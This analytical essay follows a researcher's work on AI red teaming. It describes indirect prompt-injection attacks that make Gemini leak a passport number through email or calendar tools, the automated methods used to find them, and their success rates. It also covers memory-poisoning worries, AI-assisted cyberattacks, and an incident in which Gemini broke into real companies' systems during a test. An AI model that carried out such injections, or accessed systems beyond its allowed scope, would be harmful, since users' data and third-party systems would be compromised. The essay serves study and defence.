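In his talk that autumn, Rodriguez named tool use as a main worry. A model that can operate other software, he said, "could reveal information that it shouldn't, or it could invoke a tool maliciously". He described a hypothetical image that makes a model open the user's calendar and reveal when the user is free.

DeepMind later tested a closely related attack that used text instead of an image. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Rodriguez did not co-author, describes experiments in which a made-up conversation contains a user's passport number. The user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a meeting invitation that an attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if Gemini emails the number to the attacker or writes it into the shared calendar event.

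The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so the text has to work for as many users as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{d,u}\big[A(M(u, d, x), d)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the attacker's text, $u$ is the user's request, $d$ is the private data and $M$ is the model's response. $A$ is 1 if the response delivers the data to the attacker and 0 otherwise. MITRE's red team had solved a similar problem when it designed a pattern to fool a face recognition service from many angles.

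Three programs searched for such texts automatically. In "actor-critic", one model proposes a text and another suggests improvements. "Beam search" adds random fragments and keeps those that make success more likely. "Tree of attacks" has a model rewrite the text repeatedly and keeps the versions that bring Gemini's response closest to the one the attacker wants. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the best text from each program obtained the passport number.

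| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of attacks | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, including some that used the email tool but none that used the calendar. The average success rate of attacks fell from 89% to 42%, but the best attack on the calendar still nearly always worked. These tests left out the filters that protect Google's products. A highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to create.

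The experiments also support Rodriguez's optimism about automated red teaming, which he described in his slides as a move from "artisanal" attacks to discovery with the help of machine learning. DeepMind found its first successful injections by hand, but people could not keep up with new versions of the model. Reusing old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look more secure than it was. One set succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but 18% against 2.5, and only new attacks designed for 2.5 showed how vulnerable it still was.

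Google also automated other tests. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its staff prompted some Gemini models to act as attackers and used others as judges, to look for unhelpful or biased answers as well as unsafe ones. Most of this is adversarial testing, which is easier to automate than a complete attack planned by a group.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack AI agents without giving the attack away. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against each of the 13 models. The success rates, from 0.5% to 8.5%, aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's much higher ones, because they cover all attempts, while DeepMind counted only the best text from each program. An attacker needs only one text that works, and *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that a single poisoned web page or document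 can affect many agents repeatedly with no further effort from the attacker.

More capable models have not solved the problem. *LivePI* (2026) tested the agent OpenClaw with real email, chat and web access under controlled conditions. OpenClaw remained vulnerable when running on frontier models, and hidden instructions in group chats worked most often.

Rodriguez also expected trouble from long memory. Models in 2023 remembered little between conversations, and he asked what would happen once interactions lasted for months. One danger is that an instruction the model reads could stay in its memory and take effect weeks later, after the page it came from is gone. Researchers now study such attacks, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) cites two 2026 papers on them. This research makes his concern reasonable, but it doesn't show how often real attackers use memory this way.

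The division between testing models and testing systems looks less firm. In *How Google Does It* (2026), Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act. They argue that a model alone is rarely worth attacking except to steal it. Google's AI Red Team still begins with the attacker's identity, goals and abilities, as in the 2023 talk, and it works with the traditional red team when an attack needs both teams' skills. It also draws on DeepMind's research into attacks.

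One of DeepMind's results supports Fabian. Adding a warning to the prompt against revealing private information cut the strongest calendar attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8% with the same warning, so the special training added fairly little. But the warning could also stop an assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect it would work less well against more complicated attacks. The contest gives a better reason to keep working on the models, because resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

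The 2023 slides also described a growing number of real attacks on AI. In March 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt still called such attacks rare, and gave this as one reason for red teaming, since defenders have few past cases to learn from. In 2020, by contrast, Rodriguez wanted red teams to imitate attacks that had already happened.

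## Measuring AI's use in cyberattacks, and his return to MITRE

At DeepMind, Rodriguez had mostly worked on attacks against AI. In March 2025, four months before he returned to MITRE, he published a paper about people who use AI to attack ordinary computer systems. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* proposed a way to measure how much a model would help such attackers. Rodriguez was the first author, and his co-authors, all at DeepMind, were Raluca Ada Popa, Four Flynn, Lihao Liang, Allan Dafoe and Anna Wang.

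### Why they wanted to measure cost

AI developers often test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the model must find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The score shows whether the model has a skill, but defenders can't tell from it what to do. A company that learns a model has become good at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) still doesn't know whether to buy new protection or change its emergency plans.

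The paper argues that the main danger is AI reducing the time, money and skill that attacks require. Some parts of an attack have always needed so much of these that only well-funded groups could manage them. For example, experts can take months to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. If AI makes this quick and easy, many more people can attempt attacks that depend on zero-days. An evaluation should therefore cover the whole attack chain, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's final objective, and estimate how much time, money and skill AI would save at each stage.

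The paper compares this with measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and the paper proposes tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical cyberattacks as models improve.

### From real attacks to tests

To fill the basket, they started with over 12,000 recorded instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Attackers had asked for help with persuasive business emails, for instance, and with encrypting malware. The authors combined these records with databases of past attacks and chose seven types that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

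- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page so that visitors' browsers run it.

This is close to Rodriguez's 2020 advice to imitate real attacks, and it has the same weakness, because Google can only record the attempts it notices. The seven types also overlap. Several are more like single techniques than whole attacks. For example, the paper elsewhere lists SQL injection as one way to carry out the exploitation stage.

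The researchers next looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that require the most time, skill or money. They studied detailed attack records from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert estimated the days of work and the money that every stage of two attacks would require. The experts assumed the attacker was a Google security expert of median skill with no AI tools. A second expert then commented on each estimate, or two experts made separate estimates and compared them.

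The authors converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
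| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the hijacked machines remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |

Weaponization cost $206,700 on average, or about five months of one expert's time. Some of the other averages depend heavily on a single case. The average cost of actions on objectives, for example, drops from $525,000 to $16,500 when SolarWinds is excluded.

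The choice of attacker matters more, because a stage that takes a Google expert two days may be impossible for an amateur. Such a stage could be a serious barrier without counting as a bottleneck. The paper warns that AI could let less skilled people launch sophisticated attacks, but the study wasn't designed to find the stages that hold them back.

After finding the bottlenecks, evaluators test the model on tasks that require the same skills. They are supposed to record how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. The last step combines these measurements into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more the model could save attackers.

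### Results for Gemini

The researchers tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, using 50 capture-the-flag challenges. According to the paper, these were new challenges that DeepMind developed with Pattern Labs, a security company, and did not base on public competitions, so Gemini was unlikely to have seen the answers in its training data.

For each challenge, Gemini received a goal, a description of the environment and a tool for running commands. It had 30 turns, with one command per turn, and succeeded if the flag appeared anywhere in its commands, their results or its own text.

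The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges: 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones, 1 of 12 hard ones, and both "strawman" tasks, which only check that a model can follow instructions. It often got command syntax wrong or invented options that didn't exist. It also fell back on generic strategies and got stuck trying small variations of something that had already failed.

The paper gives the results for each skill only as percentages. If each challenge belongs to one skill, only one set of whole numbers fits both these percentages and the total of 11 out of 50.

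| Skill | Reported success rate | Inferred count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

These groups are too small to show much. Gemini succeeded at one of nine reconnaissance challenges, so one more success would have doubled its rate to 22%, and its true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 50%. If Gemini were equally good at operational security and exploitation, a gap as wide as the one between them would occur by chance about 4% of the time, but it is the widest of six possible comparisons, and the chance of finding such a gap in at least one of six is higher. The challenges for one skill may also have been easier than those for another.

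The authors nonetheless conclude that AI shows "significant potential" in reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a hacked system), and that existing evaluations neglect these areas. They make a good case for testing these areas more, since real attackers were already using AI for reconnaissance. But Gemini solved only one reconnaissance challenge, so the test results don't show much potential there.

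### Whether solve rates measure cost

The amount an AI saves an attacker depends on both its solve rate and the cost of the stage, so low success at an expensive stage can matter more than high success at a cheap one. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 for a stage and an attempt with AI costs $20. An attacker who tries the AI first and hires the expert only if it fails saves $1,230 on average, even if the AI succeeds just 6.25% of the time. If the expert charges only $500, an AI with a 40% solve rate saves $180 on average. These figures assume that the attacker can easily tell whether the AI has succeeded.

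The effect on the whole attack also depends on how much each stage contributes to its cost:

$$\text{total saving} = \sum_i s_i r_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of the original cost spent on stage $i$, and $r_i$ is the fraction of that stage's cost that AI removes. By the experts' averages, an attack would cost 36% less if AI removed the whole cost of weaponization, but less than 10% less if it removed the whole cost of both installation and command and control. Yet the paper links operational security, Gemini's best skill, mainly to these last two stages.

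Evasion could still be worth more than this suggests. The experts estimated the cost of repeating attacks that had succeeded, so their figures don't include the money an attacker loses by getting caught halfway. Part of the work of evasion also happens during weaponization, when attackers write malware that avoids detection.

The paper doesn't settle the question, because it reports solve rates without a human baseline or the cost of the model's attempts. It includes a colour-coded chart of possible savings at each stage, but no numerical cost differential score for Gemini. The challenges were simpler than real attacks in that every one had a solution, which a real target may not, but harder in that the model was limited to 30 commands.

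Rodriguez and his co-authors judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash could make attackers faster and let them attack more targets, but could not give them breakthrough abilities. Its poor results on medium and hard challenges support this, at least for the set-up they used. The results don't show what larger models could do at the time, or what later ones can do.

### AI in attacks since the paper

Models have improved a lot since then. Meserole (2026) reported in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to Congress, that Anthropic's Mythos model was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking challenges. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved a complex simulated attack designed by the UK's AI Security Institute. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He warned that many public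 tests are becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models, and wanted new ones to follow realistic attacks more closely, as Rodriguez's framework does.

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds evidence about real attackers. It examines 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 actions to MITRE's ATT&CK and finds examples of all 14 tactics the framework then contained.

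Attackers mainly used AI to prepare. About 69% of the accounts used it to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). This fits the expert study, in which preparing tools was the most expensive stage, but it could also be because writing code is one of the things models do best. About 84% used AI to evade defences, which supports the paper's view that evaluators should test evasion.

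The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample wasn't random.

Their most dangerous case is a problem for any method that adds up the stages separately. A group of spies built software that let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out much of an attack by itself and decide what to do next. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of attackers with medium scores used at least as many techniques as its 30. AI mostly saved the group the work of connecting one stage to the next. ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add it. Some of the challenges in Rodriguez's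 paper required several skills at once, but the paper gives no separate result for coordination.

Criminals have also used AI on the kind of task at which Gemini 2.0 did worst. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told the same congressional hearing that a criminal group had used AI to discover a zero-day and write an exploit for it (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Google helped the software's maker fix the flaw before the group could use it on a large scale. Joyce said this was the only confirmed case her team had seen, but she expected that other attackers were already using such exploits. She added that attackers don't need the most advanced models, because older ones can find flaws with the right software built around them. Her group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a broader shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI.

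Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google confirmed three incidents in May 2026 in which Gemini broke into real companies' systems. Gemini was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had to retrieve information from a fictional company, but the company shared its name with a real one, and the testers had left internet access on by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one system, and entered the other two with login details it found in a public code repository. It stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

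Irregular ran the test. The firm used to be called Pattern Labs, according to its *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, and had therefore also helped develop the challenges for Rodriguez's paper. Rodriguez had been back at MITRE for most of a year when the incidents occurred.

The break-ins show that a model can find a real target and get in without a person directing each step. The methods were basic, so the break-ins don't show that Gemini can defeat good security. Making capture-the-flag tests more realistic gives better evidence about real attacks but, as the break-ins show, also makes it easier for a model to confuse a test with the real world if the testers fail to isolate it.

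### MITRE Fellow and government adviser

MITRE announced on 30 July 2025 that Rodriguez would return as a Fellow, one of a small group of senior scientists who lead risky technical projects and advise important government programmes. He works with hundreds of data scientists and engineers who help federal agencies use AI. They can use the Federal AI Sandbox, a supercomputer that MITRE built with the chip company NVIDIA, to train language models and work on government tasks such as military command and control or reducing fraud.

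The announcement emphasizes helping the government adopt AI more than attacking AI systems to find weaknesses. Clancy, by then MITRE's chief technology officer, said Rodriguez would "accelerate our work driving AI adoption throughout the federal government". The job still includes security but appears broader than his role at DeepMind.

MITRE (2025) announced that it would run two AI centres for NIST, one of which will use AI to detect and respond to attacks on critical infrastructure. The announcement doesn't mention Rodriguez.

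He has also worked for the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. MITRE describes him as a "special government employee" there, which usually means a temporary or part-time adviser. It says he helped the government find and adopt new technologies, but doesn't give dates.

A biography for a 2026 talk at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) also lists Rodriguez as a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The Commerce Department appointed the committee's first 27 members, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. MITRE's profile of Rodriguez doesn't mention the committee, so the claim that he is a member rests on ORNL's biography. The same biography credits him with leading the evaluations of Gemini's offensive cyber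 abilities, which fits with his being first author of the 2025 paper.

### The pace of attack and defence

Rodriguez sounds much more alarmed in the abstract of the Oak Ridge talk than in the paper. He writes that AI's offensive abilities have grown "faster than the field expected" in the past year. He says models can now find zero-days, write working exploits and carry out multi-stage campaigns from beginning to end, more cheaply and reliably than a few months earlier.

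Meserole disagrees that this was unexpected. He points to researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% in early 2026. The leading models began the year at around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. AI systems had also been finding growing numbers of real zero-days since 2024.

This is good evidence that progress was predictable, but it doesn't refute Rodriguez. SWE-bench measures how well models fix software rather than attack it, and a few people's correct forecasts don't show what most of the field expected. Meserole acknowledges that the latest models may have surprised policymakers and the public.

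Rodriguez also warns that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by "months, not years". Jack Cable, who runs Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, estimated the gap at three to six months when he testified alongside Joyce. If they are right, a company that blocks hackers from its newest model delays them only briefly. Anthropic could ban 832 accounts because it runs Claude on its own computers, but a developer can't ban people who run a downloaded model on theirs.

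Rodriguez thinks the contest depends on whether the United States can close gaps in its defences faster than an adversary can exploit them. He connects this to Genesis, a US platform for science and security, and argues that its builders will have to solve some of the hardest problems in AI security or a rival country will solve them first.

Joyce is more optimistic about the long run. She accepts that attackers may have the initiative in the short term, but believes AI could tip the balance "permanently in favor of the defender". Software companies can use the same models to find flaws in their own code before they release it, and can use AI to write and test the repairs.

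However, defenders must also fix the flaws they find. Cable testified that Anthropic had used Mythos to find and disclose over 1,500 vulnerabilities, of which 6% had been fixed by 22 May 2026. Many of the reports were probably recent, so the share should rise, but an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

The long-run advantage also depends on whether software runs out of flaws for better models to find. The evidence Cable cites is mixed. Mozilla fixed 22 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that an earlier Claude model had found, and then 271 more that it attributed to Mythos. But in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found just one new vulnerability. Programmers are also adding new code faster, much of it written by AI, and Corridor's own data suggests that 13% of the changes made by coding agents contain a security flaw.
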